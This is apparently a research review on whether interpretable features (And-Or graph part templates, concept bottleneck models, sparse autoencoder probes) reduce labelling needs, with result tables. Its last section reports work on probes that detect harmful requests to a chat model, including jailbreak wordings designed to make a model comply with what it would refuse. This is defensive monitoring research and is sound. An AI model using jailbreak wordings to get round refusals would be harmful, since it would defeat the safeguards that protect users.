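The main rival was Fast R-CNN, a standard detector of the time that uses a convolutional network to classify candidate boxes. It also got extra training on images of the animal before it saw the part annotations. These are the results for heads on Pascal VOC, a dataset with part annotations for six kinds of animal:

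| Measure | And-Or graph, 3 annotations | Fast R-CNN, 3 | And-Or graph, 12 | Fast R-CNN, 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted centre lies inside the true box | 73.0% | 32.7% | 75.1% | 54.5% |
| Predicted box matches the true box (overlap of at least half their combined area) | 29.2% | 15.5% | 34.6% | 31.3% |

With three annotations, the And-Or graph is far ahead of Fast R-CNN. With twelve, its lead in finding the centre has halved, and its lead in matching the box has almost disappeared. The box measure is somewhat unfair to the graph, which gives every box for a template the same size. Still, Fast R-CNN closes much of the gap with only twelve annotations.

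### Do cleaner patterns help?

Before anyone annotates a part, the method in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tries to separate the parts that a filter mixes together. A filter's map may have peaks on the head, the neck and the background. The method treats the map as a mixture of several patterns, each with its own expected position, plus an extra component that absorbs noise. It works down from the highest layer, using the patterns found in each layer to set the expected positions of patterns in the layer below. If an ear pattern usually lies 20 pixels above a face pattern, the method looks for it there wherever the face appears. Peaks that don't keep a steady distance from patterns in the layer above count as noise.

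The patterns were much steadier in location than whole filters. For VGG-16, location instability was 0.140 for filters and 0.064 for patterns. The researchers then built And-Or graphs from the patterns with three head annotations per animal. On 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet, the error was 0.125. The best competing method in their main comparison, a linear classifier on features from one of the network's fully connected layers, had an error of 0.184. This difference is the reduction of about a third that Zhang and Zhu report.

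However, Zhang and colleagues also compared the new patterns with those of their own earlier And-Or graphs, again with three annotations:

| Dataset | Error with earlier patterns | Error with explanatory-graph patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 animals from ImageNet | 0.134 | 0.125 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Birds | 0.092 | 0.086 |

Both versions use the same kind of network and graph but find the patterns differently. On the ImageNet animals, the earlier patterns already gave about 85% of the improvement over the linear classifier, so separating the parts more cleanly added little.

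One of the competing methods in the same experiments picks filters from the network to act as part detectors, probably the most direct use of interpretable units. With the same extra training on animal images, its error on the ImageNet animals was 0.240, worse than the linear classifier's. Combining many patterns with their usual positions relative to the part did help.

### Choosing which images to annotate

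Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, added a way to choose images for annotation. At each step, a program applies the current graph to every unannotated image, selects one, and shows a person the template and position that the graph predicts. The person gives one of five answers:

1. The prediction is correct.
2. The template is right but the position is wrong.
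3. Both are wrong.
4. The part needs a new template.
5. The part isn't in the image.

After answer 2, 3 or 4, the person draws a box around the part. For answer 3, they also give the right template and say whether the animal is facing the other way. The program uses the box to improve an existing template or add a new one.

To rank the images, the program compares two probabilities that an image contains the part. P comes from people's answers. For an image nobody has checked, P is the share of checked images that contained the part. Q comes from the graph and is proportional to exp(βS), where S is the graph's score on the image and β is a constant. The program measures the mismatch between P and Q by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of P log(P/Q) over all images, which is zero when P and Q agree on every image. It picks the image whose annotation should reduce this divergence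 most.

It can't know the effect of an annotation in advance, so it assumes that annotating image A would raise A's score to the average for annotated images. Call this increase Δ. Other images with the same template should gain Δ × exp(−4 × distance), where the distance measures how different their features are from A's. Most images do contain the part, so the researchers ignore the chance that it is absent. The expected gain is then proportional to

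Δ × Σ P(I) × exp(−4 × distance between I and A),

summed over the images I. The program therefore doesn't simply pick the image that the graph explains worst. Suppose one image scores 30 points below average and resembles no other, while another scores only 10 below but has 50 near-copies at a distance of 0.1. The odd image has an expected gain of 30, and the typical one has a gain of about 345, so the program asks about the typical one.

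Zhang and colleagues compared 10 annotations chosen this way with 30 for Fast R-CNN:

| Test | And-Or graph, 10 annotations | Fast R-CNN, 30 annotations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, Pascal VOC | 0.148 | 0.161 |
| Necks, Pascal VOC | 0.152 | 0.244 |
| Noses, muzzles and beaks, Pascal VOC | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| Heads, 30 animals from ImageNet | 0.113 | 0.105 |

In another comparison on Pascal VOC, the method with 11 annotations outperformed Fast R-CNN with 60. The figure of a sixth to a third that Zhang and Zhu cite comes from these results.

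The saving is smaller if the predicted box has to match the true one. For this test, Zhang and colleagues combined the graph with Fast R-CNN to refine the boxes. On Pascal VOC, the combination needed about two thirds as many annotations as Fast R-CNN alone. It found 33.0% of parts with 10 annotations and 47.2% with 20, while Fast R-CNN found 45.7% with 30. On the ImageNet animals, the combination with 20 annotations still found fewer parts than Fast R-CNN with 30 (64.9% against 68.6%).

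Choosing the images well seems to explain part of the gain. On birds, an And-Or graph with 20 annotations had an error of 0.108 when the images were random and 0.043 when the program chose them. But the program asked 112 questions to reach 0.043, and a person had to look at the image even for the 92 answers that produced no new box. The random baseline also looks weak, since the multi-shot experiments had already reached an error of 0.076 on bird heads with 12 annotations. The program's error of 0.063 with 10 annotations is a much smaller improvement over that result.

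Ordinary models can also select the images they would gain most from, so this advantage isn't specific to interpretable units. A fairer test would let Fast R-CNN select images in a similar way. Readable templates do let a person say that the template is wrong, in addition to correcting the box. It's unclear how much this matters, because the annotators had no training and the differences between templates were often so vague that either of two would be acceptable.

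### Removing wrong patterns by hand

The system in *Interactively Transferring CNN Patterns for Part Localization* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) depends most directly on people understanding the patterns. It starts with an And-Or graph built from three annotations. A second network turns the activations of the selected patterns back into a rough image, and a person marks the regions that don't help to locate the part. The system deletes a pattern if it lies in a marked region and its score depends mostly on the pixels there.

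Pruning reduced the error on all three datasets. The last column below, from the active question-answering experiments, gives a rough idea of what more annotations would have achieved:

| Dataset | 3 annotations | 3 annotations, then pruning | 10 annotations, chosen by the program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 animals from ImageNet | 0.135 | 0.115 | 0.113 |
| Pascal VOC, heads | 0.177 | 0.146 | 0.148 |
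| Birds | 0.092 | 0.088 | 0.063 |

On two of the datasets, pruning helped about as much as seven more annotations, but it didn't clearly save time. Zhang and colleagues report that pruning took 12.3 seconds per image, or 37 seconds for three images, while drawing a box took 3.4 seconds, or 24 seconds for seven boxes. Answering the program's questions would add some time to the 24 seconds, so the two totals are probably close.

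It's also unclear how much of the pruning needed a person. In the lower layers, people usually removed patterns outside the box around the part, and a program could do much of this using the boxes annotators had already drawn. In the higher layers, people mainly removed patterns on the background. The experiments don't include automatic pruning for comparison.

Pruning barely reduced the error of the cleaner patterns from explanatory graphs. The error fell from 0.177 to 0.175 on Pascal VOC and stayed at 0.086 on birds. Perhaps the explanatory graph had already removed the noise that people can recognize. But the pruned older patterns had a lower error on Pascal VOC, so the cleaner patterns could still have been improved in ways that people didn't find.

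### What the network had already learned

The count of three annotations doesn't include the boxes around whole animals that the researchers used to crop the images for the extra training. They also cropped the test images with the true boxes, so the systems never had to find the animal. At 3.4 seconds per box, drawing a box around every bird in the bird dataset's roughly 11,800 images would take about 11 hours, compared with 10 seconds for three part boxes.

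Leaving these boxes out is defensible because many datasets already have boxes around objects, while few have part annotations, and the same object boxes serve for every part that might be needed later. Zhang and colleagues give the example of teaching a robot to grasp a cup's handle when nobody has time to annotate hundreds of handles first. The baselines also had the object boxes, so the comparisons are fair in this respect. They show that a few part annotations are enough once a network has learned a lot about the whole object.

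Zhang and colleagues say their method succeeds because the patterns come from many images of the animal, the network's weights stay fixed, and the program avoids questions about parts that the graph already explains well. None of these reasons requires people to understand the patterns. A small classifier on top of a fixed network would also have the first two advantages. The experiments tested this idea only in a limited way, because their linear classifier used features from a fully connected layer, which preserve much less detail about position than the convolutional maps that supplied the And-Or graph's patterns. None of the competing methods trained a small classifier on those maps.

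### Part labels from image generators

Later researchers tried small classifiers on unnamed feature maps, but took the maps from networks that generate images. *DatasetGAN* uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images from random numbers. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the method scales all the generator's feature maps up to the size of the finished image and stacks them. This gives every pixel a long list of activations, and a three-layer classifier learns to predict the pixel's part label from this list.

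People label the parts in a few generated images to train the classifier. The generator can then produce any number of new images with part labels, and these can train an ordinary segmentation network. *DatasetGAN* (2021) covers seven tasks, including segmenting human faces into 34 parts and cars into 32. It reports results on a par with fully supervised methods, some of which needed up to 100 times as much annotated data. *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation* (2021) also classifies pixels by the generator's activations, and reports results competitive with supervised methods that used 10 to 50 times as many labels. Baranchuk and colleagues later extended the approach to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

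These figures aren't directly comparable with those for And-Or graphs, because labelling every pixel of a face takes far longer than drawing one box, and the GAN methods outline parts instead of finding their centres. The savings are at least as large, though, and nobody had to name a unit, inspect a pattern or arrange anything in a readable graph. The generator can also learn from unlabelled images, so the method doesn't depend on thousands of object boxes. This is strong evidence that a pre-trained network's features can greatly reduce the need for part annotations, even if those features aren't interpretable.

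### Asking for a part by name

More recent systems for open-vocabulary part segmentation aim to outline a part that the user names in words, such as "dog's ear", even if the training data had no labels for that part. A common test is Pascal-Part-116, which has 74 base part categories and 42 novel ones, according to *PartConcepts* (2026). Researchers train models on part labels for the base categories and test them on both. A new part then needs no annotations of its own, but the model has still learned from part labels for other categories.

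Methods are still improving on these tests in small steps. *PCA-Seg* (2026) reports gains of 1.9% and 1.8% over an earlier method, PartCATSeg, on ADE20K-Part-234, another dataset with base and novel categories. *UniPart* (2026), which segments parts of three-dimensional objects, notes that recent methods for this task use models trained on images and language to reduce labelling costs, but that these methods still have limited ability to handle new names. A few annotated examples are still useful for parts that such a model can't yet find by name.

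## Do models trained to predict concepts first need fewer examples?

The part detectors needed few annotations mainly because a pre-trained network had already learned a lot about the animals. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) could instead need fewer examples by learning more from each one. If an x-ray comes only with an arthritis grade, the model has to learn from the grade alone which features of the image matter. If the x-ray also comes with labels for bone spurs and joint space narrowing, the model can be trained directly to recognize those features.

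Koh and colleagues tested this by retraining their models on random subsets of the data. On the knee x-rays, a sequential CBM did about as well with roughly 25% of the images as the standard model did with all of them. On the bird photographs, CBMs offered almost no gain. The joint CBM was slightly more accurate than the standard model when photographs were scarce, while the sequential and independent CBMs were less accurate than both at every dataset size.

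### Fewer images, more labels

The standard model trains on all 21,340 x-rays and needs one label for each, its grade. The CBM needs only a quarter of the x-rays, 5,335, but each needs a grade and ten concept labels. That makes 58,685 labels, 2.75 times as many as the standard model needs.

Some labels take more work than others. Two radiologists graded each x-ray, and two assessed joint space narrowing, which accounts for two of the ten concepts. A single radiologist assessed the other eight. Each x-ray therefore takes 14 readings for the CBM and 2 for the standard model. Since the CBM needs a quarter as many x-rays, it needs 1.75 times as many readings in total. This count leaves out eight other signs that radiologists assessed but Koh and colleagues dropped because nearly all x-rays lacked them. A new project would probably also pay for some labels it couldn't use.

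Whether concept labels save money depends on how much they cost relative to images. Suppose an x-ray costs A to obtain and grade, and L to label with its ten concepts. With a quarter as many x-rays, the CBM is cheaper if (A + L)/4 < A, which means L < 3A. If a graded x-ray costs $200, its concept labels can cost up to $600. Koh and colleagues point to medicine, where a new training example may require an invasive procedure, while a doctor who is already looking at an image can label a few more signs at little extra cost. Photographs of common birds are easy to collect, so it would usually make more sense to collect more of them than to label concepts.

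However, the training x-rays come from 2,456 people, about nine each, because the dataset covers both knees over several visits. A random quarter of the x-rays would still include roughly nine in ten of these people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a CBM could work with fewer patients, and recruiting a patient may well cost more than x-raying one again.

### Why the x-rays gained and the birds didn't

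Radiologists use these same signs to decide the grade, but two x-rays with the same grade can have different signs, so each concept label adds information that the grade leaves out. The bird attributes are the same for every photograph of a species, so they add nothing about a photograph beyond its species. They only show which species resemble each other, and one list of attributes per species would show that just as well.

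It's also unclear how much the bottleneck contributed on the x-rays. The multitask model, which learns from the same concept labels without a bottleneck, nearly matched the CBM on the full dataset, but Koh and colleagues left it out of their data-efficiency comparison. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) tests models that predict concepts but also keep a direct path from the image to the answer. These hybrids generally did best, and they did no worse than an ordinary network when the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. These results suggest concept labels can help without a bottleneck.

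Predicting concepts first can help a lot when the rule that connects them to the answer is hard to learn from answers alone. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 generated images of completed Sudoku boards, half of them valid. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block contained every digit exactly once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The models could decline to answer, but had to be right on 99% of the boards they answered. A CBM answered 79.8% of the boards and a standard network 2.6%. The standard network was trained without the 27 concept labels for each board, so this comparison also doesn't show whether a multitask model would have done as well as the CBM.

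### When the mathematics favours a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which all the relationships are linear. The input X is a list of d numbers, and there are k concepts C and one answer Y:

C = XB + ε₁

Y = Cb + ε₂

B and b are the weights a model has to learn, and ε₁ and ε₂ are random noise. The noise in each concept has variance σC², which measures how much of the concept's value the input can't predict. The noise in the answer has variance σY², which measures how much of the answer the concepts can't predict.

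A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n becomes very large, the result is

(excess error of an independent CBM) / (excess error of a standard model) ≤ ((k/d)·σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²).

The formula follows from the standard result that excess error in linear regression is roughly the number of weights times the noise variance, divided by n. The standard model learns d weights from answers that contain both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about d(σY² + σC²)/n. In the CBM, the step from concepts to answer has only k weights and adds at most about kσY²/n. Errors in predicting the concepts from the d inputs add about dσC²/n. Dividing the CBM's total excess error by the standard model's gives the bound.

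For example, suppose there are 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, with σY² = 1. Excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the ratio is also roughly the fraction of the standard model's examples that the CBM needs to match its error. The last column multiplies this fraction by the 11 labels per example, assuming that both halves of the CBM are trained on the same examples.

| Concept noise σC² | Bound on the ratio | Labels needed, relative to the standard model |
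| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | (0.01 + 0.01) / 1.01 = 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 1 | (0.01 + 1) / 2 = 0.505 | 5.6 |

With concept noise σC² = 0.1, the CBM needs only a tenth of the examples but slightly more labels in total. It needs fewer labels only if σC² is below about 0.09. So a bottleneck is most useful when there are few concepts compared with inputs, and when the input predicts the concepts much better than the concepts predict the answer.

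The formula assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the answer. If an important concept is missing, more data won't fix the resulting error. The bound also approaches 1 as σY² approaches zero, so a bottleneck helps little if the concepts almost determine the answer. This may partly explain the small gain on birds, where 112 attributes almost determine the species. But linear regression is only a rough guide to a pre-trained network that chooses among 200 species.

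### Getting concepts from language models

If concept labels are the main cost, one solution is to have other models produce them. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the language model GPT-3 to write the concepts and CLIP to detect them. CLIP is a vision-language model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. The better a text fits an image, the higher the similarity of their embeddings. The method has four steps:

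1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Discard concepts that are too long, too close to a class name, nearly identical to another concept or apparently absent from the training images.
2. Use CLIP to score how well each concept fits each training image, and record the activations of the network that will become a CBM.
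3. Train a new layer on these activations, with one neuron per concept, so that each neuron's activations rise and fall with CLIP's scores. Drop any concept whose neuron doesn't follow the scores closely enough.
4. Train a final layer to predict the class from the concept neurons, using only 25 to 35 concepts per class.

A "label-free" model needs no concept labels, but its final layer still learns from the class label of every training image. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of the original network and of a version of that network with an equally sparse final layer but no named concepts.

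| Dataset | Concepts | Label-free CBM | Standard network | Standard, sparse final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 128 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 824 | 65.1% | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Birds | 211 | 74.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 43.7% | 48.6% | 38.5% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 72.0% | 76.1% | 74.4% |

The label-free CBM is two to five percentage points less accurate than the standard network. It doesn't need concept annotations, but these experiments use the full datasets, so they don't test whether it can learn from fewer images.

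Many later methods follow this recipe with different components. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also tries concepts from newer language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a language model proposes an average of 26 concepts for each CIFAR-100 class, and filters remove about a third of them. But asking for concepts class by class may not be the best approach. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a general vocabulary fixed in advance gave 2.3 to 2.9 points higher accuracy than class-by-class lists on four image models.

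### Learning from a few images per class

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, did test learning from very few images. Their method, LaBo, has GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class. It splits these into short phrases, removes the class names, and keeps about 50 concepts per class by maximizing

α × (sum of the concepts' discriminability) + β × (coverage).

The weights α and β set the balance between discriminability and coverage. Discriminability is highest when a concept fits the images of one class and no others. If p is each class's share of a concept's total similarity, the discriminability score is the sum of p log p over the classes. A concept that fits only one class scores 0, and one that fits four classes equally scores −1.39. Coverage is high when every discarded phrase has a close match among those kept. This term prevents LaBo from choosing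 50 versions of "black wings".

CLIP's similarity scores then serve directly as the concept values, and a linear layer learns how much each concept counts towards each class. Before training, LaBo gives a higher weight to a concept for the class that GPT-3 wrote it about. The comparison is with a linear probe, which learns to predict the class directly from CLIP's image embeddings. Yang and colleagues report these averages over 11 datasets:

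| Labelled images per class | LaBo | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.4% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 68.1% | 65.1% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| 8 | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| All | 85.7% | 87.4% |

LaBo leads the probe by almost 12 points with one image per class, but that lead is gone by four images per class. This is most likely because LaBo starts with information from GPT-3 about what each class looks like, while the probe learns only from the labelled images. That information matters less once there are enough images to learn from.

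CLIP can also use knowledge about the classes without a bottleneck, by comparing an image with the class names. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) reports that one version of CLIP correctly identified 45.2% of birds this way, with no labelled photographs. On the same bird dataset, using a different version of CLIP, LaBo reached 35.1% with one photograph per species and 55.7% with five, while the linear probe reached 28.4% and 55.4%. So the probe is a weak baseline with only one image per class. LaBo is at a disadvantage here because it removes the class names to avoid explanations like "it is a sparrow because it looks like a sparrow", but someone who only wants accuracy from few labels has no reason to remove them.

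*Waffling around for Performance* also casts doubt on whether the content of machine-written descriptions matters. In a method that adds GPT-written descriptions to the class names, replacing the descriptions with random words worked about as well. This result may not apply to LaBo, which has no class names to rely on. When Yang and colleagues picked each class's concepts at random from GPT-3's phrases about that class, accuracy with one image fell from 63.0% to 59.2%, so the choice of concepts made some difference.

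### A tenth of the data, compared with another CBM

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) makes a stronger claim about data efficiency. Its model, HypCBM, uses a vision-language model that places images and texts in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, because specific concepts far outnumber general ones. General concepts such as "animal" lie near the centre, and each concept has a cone that should contain the more specific things it covers.

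The activation of a concept measures how far inside its cone an image lies:

activation = max(0, η − φ/ω).

Here φ is the angle between the image and the concept's axis, ω is half the width of the cone, and η sets how strict the test is. Suppose η is 1.2 and an image is 20 degrees from the axes of two concepts. A broad concept with ω = 40 degrees has an activation of 1.2 − 20/40 = 0.7. A narrow one with ω = 15 degrees has an activation of zero, because 20/15 is more than 1.2.

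Uyterlinde and colleagues trained HypCBM and a label-free CBM on different shares of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, allowing each model 20 active concepts:

| Training images | HypCBM | Label-free CBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (500) | 43.4% | 30.2% |
| 10% (5,000) | 54.7% | 45.9% |
| All | 60.9% | 55.4% |

HypCBM trained on a tenth of the data roughly matches the label-free CBM trained on all of it. The two models use different pre-trained networks, although both learned from the same 20 million image-text pairs. On HypCBM's network, the label-free method reached 56.3% with all the data.

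The comparison shows that HypCBM needs less data than another CBM. It doesn't show that a bottleneck reduces the need for data, because the 1% and 10% tests didn't include a linear probe. With all the data, a linear probe on HypCBM's network reached 76.3%, while HypCBM reached 72.2% even without a limit on the number of concepts. In the LaBo experiments, the probe was already ahead at 16 images per class, fewer than the 50 per class in 10% of CIFAR-100.

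### How accurate are machine-made concepts?

Some generated concepts can't be seen in a photograph. LaBo's top three for the barbeton daisy included being named after the city of Barberton, and one of its top concepts for the tiger lily was a scientific name. Yang and colleagues had people check the concepts with the largest weights. On average, raters thought a concept described only 24% of the images of its class, and 14% of the ten images that CLIP scored highest for it. The blurry CIFAR images lowered these averages somewhat. On ImageNet, LaBo's concepts did better than concepts taken from WordNet definitions or Wikipedia.

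Sensible concepts can be badly labelled too. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave several CBMs the concept lists experts had used, so only the labels came from vision-language models. These labels sometimes differed considerably from the experts', and the models often gave correct answers based on poor concepts.

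A later study, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), makes a direct comparison. It scores concept predictions by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. It averages the scores for "present" and "absent", and a perfect model scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts as rare as most of these, answering "absent" every time would score about 0.45. VLG-CBM, in the last column, gets its labels from an object detector that searches each image for the concept.

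| Dataset | CBM with expert labels on all images | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic 3D shapes | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Skin lesions | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Apart from VLG-CBM on birds, the machine-labelled models are not much better at predicting concepts than a model that ignores the image. Some of them still predict the final answer very well. The label-free CBM scored 0.99 at predicting gender on the faces, compared with 0.96 for the CBM with expert labels. Since it predicted the concepts so poorly, it must have been relying on leakage.

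Skirzyński and colleagues tested for this with drawings of fictional robots, which belong to one of two types depending on their body parts. They trained one CBM with true labels for 12 concepts and a label-free CBM with CLIP's labels for the same concepts. Then they corrected the concept values that each model predicted with low confidence. The corrections raised the first model's accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7% but lowered the label-free CBM's from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to guessing.

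The corrections reduced accuracy because they erased leaked information. The label-free CBM lost a similar amount of accuracy when the researchers rounded its own concept predictions to yes or no, without changing which concepts it predicted were present. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where correcting 50 concepts lowered a label-free CBM's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%.

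### Repairing the concepts with a few expert labels

Experts may not have to label the concepts in every image. In *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), about 100 images with concept labels were enough to read the concepts out of a network trained on simple drawn shapes. For a network trained on bird images, it took 15 labelled images per species, or 3,000 for 200 species. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that its CIFAR-10 model lost only 0.2 points of accuracy when 70% of the concept labels were missing.

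In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues combine a few expert labels with a pre-trained model's embeddings. They reason that such a model can be wrong about whether a particular image shows a red bill and still place images of red-billed birds close together. Their model, VH-CBM, therefore takes only the positions of the images from the pre-trained model, not its predictions about each concept.

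Experts label the concepts in 340 images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process extends these labels to other images. It treats two images as similar to the degree

α² exp(−distance² / 2ρ²),

where the method learns the scale α and the length ρ from the data. At a distance of ρ, a labelled image has 61% of its maximum similarity to a new one, and at 3ρ it has about 1%. New images therefore take their concept values mainly from labelled neighbours, and the method reports high uncertainty for images that have none nearby. It also uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts the experts should label next. A final linear layer learns to predict the answer from the concepts.

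Debole and colleagues tried embeddings from CLIP and from DINO, a vision model that learns from images without labels. The table again gives concept F1 scores, next to those of an ordinary CBM trained on 340 labelled images.

| Dataset | Images with expert labels | Ordinary CBM | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic 3D shapes | 0.71% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
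| Celebrity faces | 1.4% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

VH-CBM beats all three machine-labelled models on every dataset. On the skin lesions, and on the birds when it uses DINO, it matches or beats the CBM that had expert labels for every image. Better pre-training probably explains much of this, since that CBM didn't use CLIP or DINO embeddings.

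A comparison with linear probes trained on the same embeddings and the same number of labelled images supports this explanation. VH-CBM beat the probes in six of the eight combinations of dataset and embedding. In the other two, faces and skin lesions with DINO embeddings, the probes did at least as well. So the Gaussian process often helps, but a simple classifier on good embeddings can sometimes repair the concepts just as well.

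VH-CBM mainly reduces the number of concept labels needed. For the birds, labeling 340 images with 112 attributes each takes at most 38,080 concept labels, compared with about 540,000 for the whole training set. The final layer still learns from the species labels of all 4,800 training photographs, which are the only labels a standard classifier needs.

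## Do features extracted from language models make a few labels go further?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents from unlabelled text, so it may already contain one for a concept we need. If it has a latent that responds to spam, for example, people could build a spam detector by labelling only enough emails to identify that latent.

The usual alternative is a linear probe on the language model's raw activations. The probe learns a weight for each of thousands of activations. With ten labelled emails, a lot of different sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and many of them would fail on new emails. Choosing a single latent leaves far fewer possibilities.

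The size of the dictionary still matters. Suppose someone labels five spam emails and five normal ones, and an irrelevant latent is active on a random tenth of all emails. The chance that it is active on exactly the five spam emails is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 6 in a million. If all the irrelevant latents behave like this, a dictionary of 16,000 latents will contain about 0.1 false matches on average, and a dictionary of a million about six. Ten labels could therefore be enough to find the right latent in the smaller dictionary, but only if the dictionary contains it. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, most SAE designs found less than a tenth of the true features.

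### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. They ran each text through Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the last token, in layer 20. They built their SAE probes in three steps:

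1. Encode the activations with an existing SAE. They used dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.
2. Compute each latent's mean activation on the positive and on the negative training examples, and keep the k latents with the largest difference. They used k = 16 and k = 128.
3. Train a logistic regression on those latents, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

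The baselines were five methods that use the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after compressing the activations to their main directions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The score is the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

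Kantamneni and colleagues call their comparison the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, an imaginary user tries every available method and picks the one with the highest AUC on validation examples. The researchers then measure that method's AUC on separate test examples. They do this with and without SAE probes among the options, and the difference in test AUC is what the user gains from having SAEs. This prevents the common mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test examples.

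| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plenty of balanced data | Nothing (up to 1,024 examples) | Slight average loss |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No average gain |

The test with wrong labels compares one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because a user can't choose reliably between methods when the validation labels are wrong too.

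With only a few examples, validation scores are noisy, so an extra option can lead the user to a worse choice. The lack of gain in the quiver test therefore doesn't prove that SAE probes are worse. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two directly, SAE probes also had a lower average AUC than plain logistic regression. The main results held up on a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

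### How a weak baseline can favour SAEs

Some earlier studies found an advantage for SAE probes. In one of them, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. This can help if the evidence appears early in a long text.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same thing on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes had beaten the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. With the highest activations, they won on 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baselines a way to use the whole text as well. The new probe's score is

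Σ softmax(xₜ · q) × (xₜ · v),

summed over the tokens t, where xₜ is the list of activations at token t. The probe learns two lists of weights. The first, q, determines how much each token counts (the softmax makes these shares add up to 1), and the second, v, determines what the token contributes to the answer. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins came from comparing a method that reads the whole text with methods that read one position.

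*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post. But the positive results don't all have the same explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that the studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and ways of combining tokens, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

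### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model to comply with something it would normally refuse. Some of the harmless examples looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team then tested the probes on requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

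A linear probe on the raw activations did better than the SAE probes on these new requests, with an AUC of 0.999. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe that depends on a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training examples well. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

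Part of the problem was the SAE, which seems to have discarded information that the probes needed to generalise. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.048 on new ones.

The SAEs did help the linear probe in one way, by revealing that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned some of these patterns and generalised less well.

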